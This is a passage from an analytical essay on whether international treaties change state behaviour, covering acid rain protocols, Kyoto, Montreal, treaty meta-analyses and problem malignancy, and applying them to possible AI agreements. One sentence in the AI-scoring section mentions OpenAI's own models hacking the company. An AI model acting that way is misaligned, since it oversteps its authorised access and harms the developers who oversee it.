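Isaksen ran a difference-in-differences analysis on her own data to find out why her results differed from Aakvik and Tjøtta's. The choice of comparison countries mattered little. Moving the start from 1980 to 1985 made the estimated effect smaller. The effect disappeared when she gave every country its own trend line, as Aakvik and Tjøtta had done to deal with self-selection.

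An invented example shows how a trend line can do this. A country's emissions stay at 100 for ten years, then fall by 4 a year for ten years after it joins a treaty. A comparison country stays at 100 throughout. Ordinary difference-in-differences puts the average effect at 22. If the model also includes a straight trend for the country across all twenty years, the best-fitting trend falls by 2 a year. That trend accounts for 20 of the 22 points and leaves the treaty with an effect of 2, so most of the treaty's gradual effect is wrongly counted as a decline that was under way all along.

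An earlier draft of Aakvik and Tjøtta's paper supports her diagnosis. The draft (Aakvik and Tjøtta 2007), which had the same title and covered the same number of countries and the same years, found that Helsinki had reduced emissions by about 3 per cent a year and Oslo by about 4. A reduction of 3 per cent a year compounds to 22 per cent over eight years, which is close to Isaksen's figure. The draft gave each country a steady growth rate and looked for a change in that rate after the treaty. The published model gave each country a curved trend, which can bend downwards in the middle of the period and so absorb the change the draft had found.

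Isaksen's estimate for Helsinki also has a weakness, because the gap had already reached 23 points in 1984, a year before states adopted the protocol, and hardly widened afterwards. When she starts counting in 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, she finds no significant effect. She argues that 1980 is the right start because the 1979 convention was mainly about sulphur and states could expect a protocol to follow. If so, she has measured the effect of the whole cooperative process. But Britain and the United States had also joined the convention, and they have large weights in her synthetic controls. Excluding all convention members from the controls raises the average gap from 18 points to 28, although an alternative estimate less sensitive to extreme cases rises only from 17 to 19.

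Self-selection could also produce the same pattern. Isaksen matched countries on their emissions before 1980 but sorted them into members and non-members by whether they later ratified. A country that had cut deeply by 1984 for domestic reasons would have found it easy to sign in 1985. She mentions this possibility in a footnote but cannot rule it out with her data. There is good evidence that the countries that ratified Helsinki acted differently from similar countries in the early 1980s, but much weaker evidence that the protocol was the cause.

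The findings for the other two protocols are easier to accept because the gaps appeared after the start date and then grew. For nitrogen oxides, Isaksen's estimate also agrees with Bratberg and colleagues' estimate, since a difference of 2.1 per cent a year comes to about 10 per cent after five years. Members had promised only not to increase their emissions. On average they kept that promise, while emissions in the synthetic controls rose by 20 per cent between 1987 and 1994.

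European law may account for part of the effect. The European Communities adopted a directive on large power and industrial plants in the same month as the Sofia Protocol, and in 1993 the European Union required catalytic converters in new cars. Isaksen thinks the protocol probably contributed to these laws because they came after the meeting in Sofia. But the directive on plants came only about three weeks after the meeting, which is too short an interval to show that the protocol led to it.

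Sources disagree even on how far nitrogen oxide emissions fell. Helm and Sprinz put the cut between 1987 and 1994 at 14 per cent, while the protocol's website, as cited by Bratberg and colleagues, put it at 9 per cent. In Isaksen's data, the average member's emissions did not change. The studies cover different countries, and Isaksen used emissions per head, which she calculated from fuel use and industrial activity rather than taking them from governments' reports. The published version of her paper (Isaksen 2020) used a generalised form of the synthetic control method and again found that all three protocols had cut emissions well below what they would have been without the treaties.

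### Kyoto: cuts at home and carbon from abroad

According to *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026), the UN climate secretariat reported that the emissions of 37 countries had fallen by 22 per cent in the Kyoto Protocol's first period. That is over four times the target of 5 per cent below 1990 levels, but heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed just after 1990, which cut emissions there regardless of the protocol.

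Estimates that try to remove such influences are much lower. Nguyen and colleagues cite two of about 7 per cent. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found a reduction of that size in domestic emissions, using data from 1995 to 2007 on 40 countries with commitments. Nada Maamoun found a similar reduction by applying a generalised synthetic control to data from 1995 to 2012 on 153 countries. The agreement between two methods makes the estimate more credible, but a separate study of 12 EU countries found no effect.

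Aichele and Felbermayr also looked at countries' carbon footprints, which count the emissions from making all the goods a country consumes, including imports. Footprints did not fall along with domestic emissions, because more of the carbon in the footprints of countries with targets came from imports. If a country closes a steelworks and buys the same steel from a state without a target, its own emissions fall but global emissions do not. The protocol may therefore have changed behaviour in the countries it bound while doing little to reduce global emissions.

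Nguyen and colleagues studied 197 countries from 1990 to 2020 and tried to correct a fault in earlier work that arises because countries ratified Kyoto at different times. An ordinary difference-in-differences model may, for example, compare Australia, which ratified in 2007, with New Zealand, which ratified in 2002. If the treaty is still reducing New Zealand's emissions after 2007, the model underestimates Australia's reduction and can even show an increase. Nguyen and colleagues therefore predicted each country's emissions from observations made before ratification, including those of countries that had yet to ratify, and compared the predictions with actual emissions. They conclude that ratifying Kyoto significantly reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

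Ratification is probably the wrong thing to test. Most ratifying states were developing countries that had promised no cuts, so an average over all of them is weak evidence about binding limits. Fiji and the Maldives, which were among the first to ratify, in 1998, and Afghanistan, which was the last, in 2013, had no targets. The protocol may still have affected such countries, since it let rich states pay for emission cuts in poorer ones, but the effect would have come from that money and not from a limit. Nguyen and colleagues also write that every country ratified, although the United States never did. By the last years of their data, hardly any non-ratifying countries were left for comparison. Aichele and Felbermayr test more directly whether limits work, because they focus on countries with commitments.

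Nguyen and colleagues found no clear effect from the Doha Amendment, which set new targets for 2013 to 2020. It entered into force on the last day of that period.

### Did the ozone treaty cause the first cuts?

James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries' early cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under the Montreal Protocol, the environmental treaty with the best reputation, were voluntary. *Two Cheers for International Law*, an essay in the Wilson Quarterly, summarises their argument as saying that the treaty formalised a reduction already under way. Bratberg and colleagues use game theory to describe the finding, saying that the agreed ceilings were closer to what each government would have chosen for itself than to a cooperative outcome. If so, actual performance in the Oslo-Potsdam formula would be almost equal to the no-regime counterfactual, and the treaty's early score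 would be close to zero.

Companies may have made those cuts early because they expected regulation. Governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the protocol in 1987, and the protocol entered into force in 1989. Cuts made before the protocol was binding would therefore not necessarily have happened without it. Isaksen's sulphur estimates have the same ambiguity.

Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right about the first years, their finding does not extend to the later ones. The original protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. A government willing to give up the easiest uses, such as spray cans, without a treaty might never have given up the rest. Researchers cannot settle this with the methods described above, because every UN member state eventually joined, leaving no outside group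 for comparison. The usual view that the protocol was highly effective therefore depends on a judgement about how CFC production would have changed without it.

### Averaging over 224 studies

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues tried to find out how treaties perform on average. The title of their 2022 paper states its conclusion: *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail for the meta-analysis, which combines results statistically, and that the team analysed 53 treaties.

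The table combines the results for each policy field with a count of treaties from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. A treaty counts as having enforcement if it provides for sanctions against members that break it.

| Policy field | Treaties | With enforcement | Measurable effect in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No |

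Some treaties seemed to do harm. After countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, studies recorded more child labour and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they risk little by breaking them. One study found less torture a year after countries signed the Convention Against Torture, and another found more. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, had some of the best social results, and studies associated it with a fall in child labour.

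The team also compared four features of treaty design. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement did better. Procedures for complaints, overseeing members and sharing information made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

That advice goes well beyond the evidence. Of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance, two had enforcement, and both were environmental. Anything else that set those two apart, such as a cheap remedy or a small group of polluters, would look like an effect of enforcement. According to Poirier, trade treaties worked with or without enforcement. The team had already published a plan for the comparison in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not choose it after seeing the results. However,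 the plan counted public criticism, or "naming and shaming", as a form of enforcement, while the published finding concerns sanctions such as fines and expulsion.

The method of averaging is another difficulty. To combine studies of outcomes as different as torture and tariffs, the team converted each result into a *z*-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty). If a treaty cut emissions by 10 per cent and the standard error was 8, *z* is 1.25. With a standard error of 2, the same cut has a *z* of 5. The statistic measures how clearly an effect was detected, not how large it was. This probably favours trade, where researchers have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries and can detect small changes. It also means that a field with no measurable effect may contain treaties that worked. In Isaksen's study, no country's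 result was significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although she estimated that France's sulphur emissions averaged 29 points below the counterfactual.

Studies that measured from a treaty's signing found the largest effects. Hoffman reports that effects were much smaller when measured from ratification and absent when measured from entry into force. The team's explanation is that negotiation changes governments' behaviour through attention and social pressure, and that the later legal steps add little. Helsinki suggests a different explanation. Isaksen's estimated effect also disappeared when she measured from entry into force, because members had already made their cuts and the method treated the reduced levels as the starting point. If governments act early because they expect to be legally bound, the law does affect their behaviour, even if nothing changes when it takes effect.

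Smaller negotiations also produced better results. Poirier mentions fewer than about five countries as favourable, and he and Hoffman suggest that large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it. But the successful forums included the World Trade Organization and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, where states negotiate trade and finance, so the better results may be due to the subject as much as to the size of the meeting.

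### What the record is worth for AI

Most of the treaties outside trade and finance in Hoffman and colleagues' analysis had no effect that researchers could detect, though governments presumably hoped for more from all of them. Forecasters should therefore start out doubtful about an AI agreement. Its existence, or a large number of signatures, would be little reason to expect safer AI. But the European protocols suggest that such an agreement could still work. The Sofia Protocol had no sanctions, yet the best estimates are that within a decade it kept nitrogen oxide emissions 10 to 20 points below where they would otherwise have been.

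The average effect is a poor guide to the agreement closest to being concluded, an alert channel between the United States and China. Hoffman and colleagues included only treaties among more than two countries, so this channel would not have qualified for their sample. Their finding that information sharing made no difference also applies less to an alert channel, because its purpose is to pass on information, while the treaties they studied used shared information to get states to do something else, such as cut pollution or stop torture. The finding applies more to a testing agreement, whose parties would exchange results in the hope that developers then fix or withhold dangerous models.

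A limit on AI training might have a problem like Kyoto's. If developers moved large training runs to countries outside the treaty, the parties' own figures would improve, but the danger would remain. For Kyoto, researchers could add up the carbon emitted in making imported goods, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted. To do the same for AI, they would first have to find out about the foreign training runs.

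If states conclude an AI agreement, the methods in this section will be of limited help in judging it. A synthetic control combines countries outside the agreement to resemble a member. No mix of states with small AI industries could reproduce the United States or China, and if both joined, no comparable country would remain outside. The significance test also requires many comparison countries. With one member and 41 comparison countries, the strongest possible result is to rank first out of 42, which has a 2.4 per cent probability of happening by chance, just enough to pass the usual test. With three comparison countries, the strongest result is first out of four, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

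Isaksen could also match countries on a decade of emissions before the first treaty. No similar record exists for serious AI incidents, and developers often keep the size of their training runs secret. Even a long record of compute would be hard to use, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can do.

Spillovers would be worse than for air pollution, because people in every country can use a model's weights or a new training method once a developer publishes them. A limit in one country therefore changes what developers elsewhere can build. Early action might also go in the opposite direction. States got credit under the 1980 baseline for sulphur cuts they made before the protocol existed, but a coming cap on training would give developers a reason to start their largest runs before it applied. Comparing the last year before the cap with the first year after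 it would then overstate the treaty's effect.

Without non-members for comparison, researchers can compare a treaty's members with their own past. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* does this for global cigarette consumption, using a method called interrupted time series. The method fits a trend to consumption before the treaty, extends it forward and measures how far actual consumption departs from it. This projection is believable because smoking habits change slowly, but AI development changes too quickly for the same approach. A new technique or a chip shortage in the same year as an AI treaty would be indistinguishable from the treaty's effect.

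Evidence from individual companies would be more useful than comparisons between states. If a treaty set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and developers then trained an unusual number of models just below it, that would be good evidence that they were responding to the rule, though not that the world was safer. Before states sign, forecasters could also record how large they expect training runs to become in each following year without a treaty. Their figures would be judgements, like those Helm and Sprinz collected, but nobody could adjust them later to fit what happened.

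## Problem malignancy

Some treaties change behaviour and others do not, and the problems they address may be part of the reason. Political scientists call a problem malign when the parties' interests conflict, so that each gains by not doing its share, and benign when their interests are compatible.

Arild Underdal, who proposed the two benchmarks behind the Oslo-Potsdam score, developed this idea of malignancy with Edward Miles and others in a 2002 book, *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*. They trace malignancy to three features of a problem, which Underdal calls incongruity, asymmetry and cumulative cleavages.

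### Where conflicts of interest come from

Incongruity means that a state's own calculation of costs and benefits leaves out much of what its actions do to others. In the lake example, the state that pays for treatment counts only a quarter of the benefit, and with ten equal states around the lake it would count a tenth. Competition has a similar effect, because a state that gains at a rival's expense does not subtract the rival's loss from its own gain.

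Asymmetry means that the parties are in different positions, so that what helps one hurts another. The four states on the lake all pollute and all suffer from the pollution. Along a river, the upstream state pollutes and the downstream state suffers, so the upstream government would pay to clean the river without benefiting from it.

Cleavages are cumulative when the same states would lose on every issue. If an upstream state pollutes a river but needs a port that the downstream state controls, the two can trade clean water for access to the sea. If the upstream state also controls the port, the downstream state has nothing to offer.

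A problem can be costly to solve and still be benign. Suppose treatment cost each state 30 million dollars a year but brought it 50 million in cleaner drinking water. Every government would build the treatment plants without a treaty. Cost creates a conflict of interest only when it exceeds what a state gains from its own effort.

Underdal also treats poor understanding of a problem as a second source of difficulty, separate from malignancy, so that researchers can ask which of the two is the greater obstacle. Governments may know exactly how sewage harms a lake and still refuse to pay to stop it, or they may all want to stop a disease that is killing their fish but not know what causes it.

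### Two databases of regimes

Two research projects have tried to answer that question quantitatively. The Oslo-Seattle project produced the 2002 book, and a second group built the International Regimes Database. In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) ran the same kinds of analysis on data from both projects. All three had worked on one project or the other, so the comparison was not independent.

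| | Oslo-Seattle | International Regimes Database |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | 14 | 23 |
| Cases | 44, of which 37 usable | 92 elements, giving 172 sets of codes |
| Variables | 33 used | More than 200 |
| Coders | The project's own researchers, working from case studies | Experts, usually one political scientist and one lawyer |
| Malignancy | Type of problem as the parties saw it, plus asymmetry and cleavages | Incentives to disobey, plus incompatible interests |
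| Average malignancy (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Both projects increased their number of cases by dividing regimes into components, such as separate protocols, and into periods before and after a major change. The larger database contains 172 codings of 92 elements, because two experts independently coded 80 of the elements and one expert coded the other 12. A calculation that treats two codings of the same element as separate cases will make its results look more certain than they are.

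Oslo-Seattle also includes non-environmental cases, such as satellite telecommunications and the nuclear non-proliferation regime, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nuclear proliferation is the only security problem to which the project applied its idea of malignancy.

Hindsight may bias the malignancy scores, because the coders usually knew how each case had turned out. Someone who has just described a failed fishery may remember its politics as harder than they looked at the start. Malignancy would then seem to predict failure partly because knowing about the failure had raised the score. Oslo-Seattle coders record how the parties saw the problem, which helps a little, but they still have to reconstruct those views afterwards.

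The experts also differed from one database to the other. For regimes that appear in both, Breitmeier and colleagues found no systematic difference in the malignancy scores, but they did find one in the scores for the balance of power. Where those scores diverged, the larger database gave the states pressing for action the stronger position about 70 per cent of the time.

Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, objects that a single malignancy score combines features that need different remedies. Two problems may get the same score even though one needs compensation for an upstream state and the other needs inspectors. The choice of components can also change the findings. When Breitmeier and colleagues measured malignancy in the larger database by incentives to break the rules instead of incompatible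 interests, one of their results about power reversed.

### Malignancy alone, and with uncertainty

The table shows how strongly each source of difficulty correlates with success. A correlation of −1 would mean that success falls along a perfect straight line as difficulty rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Each figure is the average of several correlations, each calculated with one other factor held constant.

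| Database | Measure of success | Uncertainty | Malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle | Change in behaviour | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Oslo-Seattle | Progress towards the collective optimum | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| International Regimes Database | Compliance that the regime caused | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| International Regimes Database | Improvement in the problem that the regime caused | −0.20 | −0.31 |

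Malignancy is a weak predictor in the Oslo-Seattle database, where its correlation of −0.11 with results accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation. Breitmeier and colleagues also give a range of −0.02 to −0.09 for this correlation, which cannot be right if the average is −0.11, but all of these numbers are close to zero. Malignancy is a somewhat better predictor in the other database, where a correlation of −0.31 accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation.

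The two databases' results may be consistent with each other. With about 35 cases, a measured correlation of −0.11 is compatible with a true correlation from roughly −0.4 to 0.2, a range that includes the larger database's results. When Breitmeier and colleagues estimated the influence of several factors at once, the influence of malignancy by itself was not statistically distinguishable from zero in either database.

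Malignancy does more harm when combined with uncertainty. Underdal found in the Oslo-Seattle cases that good knowledge of a problem reduced the effect of conflicting interests, while high uncertainty and high malignancy together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Breitmeier and colleagues call this combination "lethal" for problem solving. One reason may be that a government with a motive to delay can use scientific doubt as an excuse. Britain did so in the early years of the European acid rain regime, saying the evidence was too inconclusive to justify action.

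The larger database shows a similar but weaker interaction for improving the problem, and none for compliance. Using that database, Breitmeier and colleagues also added the two scores into one scale. Each step up the scale was associated with 58 to 78 per cent lower odds that a regime had done much to improve the problem, depending on the other variables in the model. This is good evidence that the two difficulties matter jointly, but weaker evidence that they reinforce each other, since the sum would also predict failure if each reduced the odds of success independently.

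Steinar Andresen, who co-wrote the Oslo-Seattle book, later helped to write a commentary on six environmental regimes that gives uncertainty less weight than the book does. In *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) argue that political conflict matters much more than scientific certainty, and that where conflict is strong, regimes tend to fail even if scientists agree. Their plainest example is climate change, where emissions have kept rising since states set up the regime in 1992, although most governments accept the scientific findings.

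The correlations do not support this as a general rule, since uncertainty is at least as strongly correlated with low effectiveness as malignancy is in three of the four rows. But an average over several dozen cases could easily hide a limit to how much knowledge helps. It may help states through moderate conflicts of interest but do much less when the stakes are as high as they are for climate. Too few regimes deal with problems of that size for either database to show whether this is true.

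### From 19 to 1 down to 1 to 8

Underdal expressed the spread between easy and hard cases as odds. When a regime with high problem-solving capacity, meaning strong institutions, able leadership and a favourable balance of power, took on a benign and fairly well understood problem, the odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1. When a regime with low capacity took on a malign problem with high uncertainty, they were 1 to 8. To turn odds into a probability, divide the chances of success by the total:

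- best case: 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95, or 95 per cent
- worst case: 1 / (1 + 8) = 0.11, or about 11 per cent

The figures cannot support an estimate of an AI treaty's chances based on which case it resembles. The cases compared differ in malignancy, uncertainty and capacity all at once, so the figures do not show how much of the gap comes from malignancy. There are also only 37 cases, divided among several combinations. If the worst group held nine cases and one success, a single further success would have doubled its rate to 22 per cent. Finally, the figures count changes in behaviour, which are more common than solutions.

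The sample also leaves out every problem on which states failed to form a regime. Those problems were probably among the most malign, so a forecast made before an agreement exists should start lower than the success rate of the regimes in the sample.

The models predict poorly even within their own data. In the larger database, a model based on uncertainty, malignancy, power and voting rules correctly sorted 63 per cent of cases by how far the regime had improved the problem, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. When Breitmeier and colleagues used similar models to explain changes within a regime over time, the models did fairly well for most improvements. But they missed every decline, and none of the declines they predicted took place.

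### Difficult problems or poor treaties?

Young argues that the design of a regime often matters more than whether its problem is benign or malign. He points out that states on mostly friendly terms have managed Atlantic tuna badly, while leading states set up a successful regime for Antarctica at the height of the Cold War.

The examples do not quite support the claim, because friendly governments can still face a malign problem. Tuna are valuable and cross many boundaries, and each boat that holds back leaves fish for others to catch. Antarctica in 1959 was remote and had little that anyone could profitably extract, so the United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by leaving it alone, even though they were bitter rivals. The two examples do show that hostility between governments is a poor guide to how hard a particular agreement will be.

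The problem a treaty addresses also shapes the treaty's rules. Mitchell compares the Montreal Protocol with the convention on trade in endangered species. A limited number of factories made the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while millions of people could smuggle animals and plants. This difference made the ozone treaty easier to enforce, and it also influenced the enforcement rules that states wrote into each agreement. If a researcher finds that treaties with certain rules work better, the reason may therefore be that those treaties address easier problems. Mitchell recommends comparing agreements on nearly identical problems, such as those on high-seas tuna fisheries.

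Stokke (2024), in *Climate Change and Institutional Resilience in Arctic Environmental Governance*, comes close to this with four fish stocks in northern waters. Norway and Russia manage cod and Greenland halibut through a joint commission with firm rules. A larger group of parties manages mackerel and herring through looser meetings. All four stocks have shifted as the sea has warmed and their numbers have changed. Stokke scores each year's quotas by dividing the catch scientists recommended by the catch governments allowed, capped at 1. In 2012 scientists recommended 639,000 tonnes of mackerel and governments allowed 927,000, for a score of 0.69.

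Cod scored at least 0.9 in every year but one between 2005 and 2020. Mackerel scored poorly for years after the fish spread into new waters and Iceland and Greenland claimed shares. Governments exceeded the scientific advice on mackerel by 37 per cent on average while they lacked an agreement that included everyone. Stokke points out that both theories fit this contrast, because cod had the stronger institution but also fewer parties and a smaller shift in where the fish lived.

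Halibut is the better test. The stock moved about as far as mackerel did, yet its score under the joint commission stayed between 0.8 and 0.9. Norway accepted a smaller share once a joint scientific group had confirmed the shift, although the two countries also set the total catch limit above the scientific advice, so that Norway's catch did not have to fall. This partly supports Young, because a firm institution held up under strain. But the halibut case involved only two states, and one stock is not enough evidence to settle the argument. Institutional design probably matters more when the conflict of interest is moderate than when it is severe.

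### Why ozone was easier than climate

The Montreal Protocol and the climate treaties both deal with gases that mix through the whole atmosphere, and both had support from international scientific bodies. They differed much more in what they required states to give up.

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the substitutes too. CFCs were only a small part of the business of DuPont, the largest producer. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy, millions of firms and households burn them, and coal companies have no other product to sell.

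Estimates made at the time show that the United States had a much stronger economic incentive to join the Montreal Protocol than the Kyoto Protocol. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars and bring benefits of about 3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths far in the future. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefit would still have been about 1.4 trillion. For the Kyoto Protocol, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated in 2000 that the United States would pay about 325 billion dollars and gain about 12 billion.

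The United States therefore had no reason to free ride on ozone. Its own cuts were worth about 65 times what they cost, and they would still have been worth more than they cost if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold. This helps explain why the United States pressed for a treaty, and it is consistent with Murdoch and Sandler's claim that the first cuts were voluntary. It also means that the ozone treaty is weak evidence that treaties can overcome a serious conflict of interest.

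Climate change also scores badly on asymmetry. Underdal (2017), in *Climate Change and International Relations (After Kyoto)*, points to the mismatch between the countries that cause the problem and those most vulnerable to it, and to the very long delay between paying for cuts and benefiting from them. The industrialised countries that made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals were also vulnerable to the damage, because many of their people had the pale skin that ultraviolet light harms most. Two assessments of the climate regime, *The Climate Regime* (2011) and *Regime Effectiveness* (2015), rate its effectiveness as low and give the problem's malignancy as a main reason.

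However, a problem's malignancy can change. DuPont cut back its research on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. The prospect of regulation thus helped to produce the substitutes that made compliance cheap. Kyoto's low benefits also partly reflect its design, since it set no emissions limits for developing countries and so could not do much for the climate however hard its members tried.

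The ozone regime also slowed when it reached a harder case. In 1992 its parties added methyl bromide, a poison that farmers used to sterilise soil, to the list of controlled substances. American strawberry growers, among others, said they had no adequate replacement, and the United States obtained exemptions for years after the 2005 deadline. The treaty and its institutions were the same as for CFCs, but this time the costs fell on a group that could not profit from the substitute.

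### Scoring the three AI agreements

The Oslo-Seattle scale for type of problem runs from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign). The index that Breitmeier and colleagues use counts asymmetry and cleavages only for problems of type 3 or 4, presumably because differences between parties do little harm when they all want the same thing. The table applies this scheme to the test cases. The scores are judgements from public evidence, and another coder could reasonably score any case a point higher or lower.

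| Agreement | Type of problem | Asymmetry | Cumulative cleavages | Overall malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert agreement | 2 | Not counted | Not counted | Low |
| Testing agreement | 3 | Medium | Medium | Moderate to high |
| Training limit | 4 | High | Medium | Very high |

A government that sends an alert admits a failure, while much of the immediate benefit goes to the country that receives it, which is a mild form of incongruity. But each side can expect to need a warning at some point, and the sender also gains if its alert stops the other from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack. Lonergan observes that the channel would not shift the balance of AI power. These features justify a malignancy score of 2.

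Some cases are harder than the average. Three of the four developers behind the incidents of summer 2026 are American, so the United States might have more to report than China. An accident in a military system would rate a 4, because the alert would reveal a secret to the rival most able to use it. The theory is also less useful for benign problems, since Breitmeier and colleagues found that models built on conflicting interests explain them poorly. A low score therefore removes one reason to expect failure but does not predict success.

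The incongruity is stronger for a testing agreement, because each state bears the full burden of delaying its own developers. But a dangerous model is likely to harm its own country's networks first, so the protection a government gains from testing offsets a good part of that burden. Sharing test results creates the asymmetry, because the country with the better models reveals more and learns less.

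The cleavages between the United States and China rate only medium. The two governments disagree about trade, chips and global regulation, but the United States has the better chips and China processes most of the world's rare earths, so neither would lose on every issue and each has something to trade.

A training limit rates a 4 because a state that breaks it may gain much more than it saves by not complying. Asymmetry is also high, because the leader gives up the most under a cap and a country that is behind may suspect that the cap is meant to keep it behind. The mackerel dispute shows that a division parties accept one year can break down when the fish move. An AI agreement could break down in the same way, because countries' relative positions in AI change faster than fish stocks do.

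In some respects even this agreement looks easier than a climate treaty. A handful of companies train frontier models, as a handful made CFCs. The countries that create the danger are also exposed to it, as OpenAI was when its own models hacked it. If the forecasts of early danger are right, the benefits of restraint would arrive within years rather than generations. But no company can offer a safe substitute for a more capable model, and substitutes for CFCs were what helped the ozone treaty most.

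### The objection from arms control

If AI decides who wins wars, treaties on sulphur emissions and fishing may be the wrong evidence to use. According to this objection, which Finke's comparison with arms control supports, agreements between armed rivals are the right guide for AI, and the environmental evidence will make AI treaties look more promising than they are.

Malignancy can at least represent such a rivalry. For example, two states might be considering a cap on training. Each state that keeps the cap loses 3 units of income and reduces risk for both states, a benefit worth 2 units to each. In the second column of the table below, a state that breaks the cap while the other keeps it also gains a strategic lead worth 5 units, and the other state loses 5.

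| What the two states do | Payoff to the first state, without rivalry | Payoff to the first state, with rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the cap | 1 | 1 |
| Neither keeps it | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first breaks it | 2 | 7 |
| Only the first keeps it | −1 | −6 |

Keeping the cap together, rather than both breaking it, still benefits the states as much as before. But rivalry has raised both the gain from cheating and the loss from being the only one to comply from 1 unit to 6, which makes the agreement much harder to keep.

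The same arithmetic shows why beliefs about risk matter so much. Write *b* for what a state's own restraint is worth to it, *c* for the cost and *r* for the value of the lead. A state will hold back without any treaty if

*b* > *c* + *r*

In the table, *b* is 2 and *c* + *r* is 8. A government convinced that the next training run might well kill its own citizens could put *b* at 10, and the problem would become benign even between enemies. A government that thinks the danger is remote will see the problem only as a race. Experts disagree about the size of *b*, so a training limit combines high malignancy with high uncertainty, the combination with the worst outcomes in the Oslo-Seattle data.

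The databases only partly address the objection. The Oslo-Seattle sample includes non-proliferation, but one security regime among 14 cannot show that the pattern holds for security in general. Breitmeier and colleagues warn that findings may not carry over between policy fields. They write that models of collective action do fairly well for the environment and trade but seem much less useful for human rights.

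The two fields overlap more than the objection assumes. Young's example, the Antarctic Treaty, is also an arms control treaty, since it bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. Norway, a NATO member, has continued to manage fish stocks with Russia since the invasion of Ukraine. Stokke reports that their coast guards kept cooperating on inspections even though military cooperation had been suspended since 2014. He adds that security concerns could still end the arrangement. These cases suggest that rivals can keep an agreement when its subject is narrow and neither gains a military edge by breaking it.

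An alert agreement could meet that description, so the objection barely weakens the case for one. A testing agreement would meet it only if the results the parties exchange reveal little about how to build a stronger model. The objection is largely right about a training limit, because the parties are competing mainly for the lead that a violator would gain. In that case, forecasters should give more weight to the arms control record, although governments keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

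## Shared knowledge of the problem

Suppose the four states on the lake are unsure whether their sewage is what kills the fish, and each puts the probability at *p*. Treatment still costs a state 3 million dollars a year, and it is worth 1 million to each state only if sewage is the cause. If all four treat their sewage, each can expect to get back 4*p* million. The treaty is therefore worth signing only if

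4*p* > 3

which means that *p* must be above 0.75. Research that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.95 turns the treaty from a bad bargain into a good one. All four governments have to accept the research, since one that still puts *p* at 0.5 will stay out. But research cannot persuade a state to act alone, because even a government that is certain gets back only 1 million for the 3 million it spends.

If real treaties work like this, most successful regimes should have good knowledge of their problem, and so should many failed ones.

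### Finding combinations of conditions

Regression estimates the influence of each factor separately. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), developed by the sociologist Charles Ragin, identifies combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome. In the simplest form of QCA, the researcher marks every condition as present or absent, lists the combinations that led to success, and removes any condition that made no difference.

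The table shows four invented regimes. Pushers are states that press for stronger action.

| Good knowledge | Powerful pushers | Majority voting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Yes | Yes | No | Success |
| Yes | No | Yes | Failure |
| No | No | No | Failure |

The two successes differ only in how the parties vote, so voting can be left out of the explanation. Good knowledge combined with powerful pushers is therefore a pathway to success.

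The example also shows a weakness of the method. No regime in the table has powerful pushers and poor knowledge. If such a regime existed and had succeeded, knowledge would drop out of the pathway too. Without that case, knowledge stays in whether or not it matters, unless the researcher makes an assumption about how the missing case would have turned out. The results also depend on where the researcher draws the line between good and poor knowledge.

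### Knowledge in the two databases

Breitmeier and colleagues applied QCA to both their databases. In the Oslo-Seattle data, a solid knowledge base appears in every pathway to high effectiveness except one, which combines powerful pushers with a strong institution. Poor knowledge appears in six of the nine pathways to low effectiveness. In the International Regimes Database, solid knowledge appears in every pathway to high compliance and to improvement in the problem, but many regimes failed even though their problem was well understood. The lake example predicts this pattern.

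In the larger database, all the pathways to success involve benign problems. For malign ones, Breitmeier and colleagues had only 10 or 11 usable cases and found no pathway to success that met their minimum number of observations. The evidence that knowledge helps with malign problems therefore comes from around 20 Oslo-Seattle cases. The pathways also overlap, because the researchers sorted the same few dozen cases several times using different conditions and outcomes, so twelve pathways that include knowledge would be much weaker evidence than twelve separate studies.

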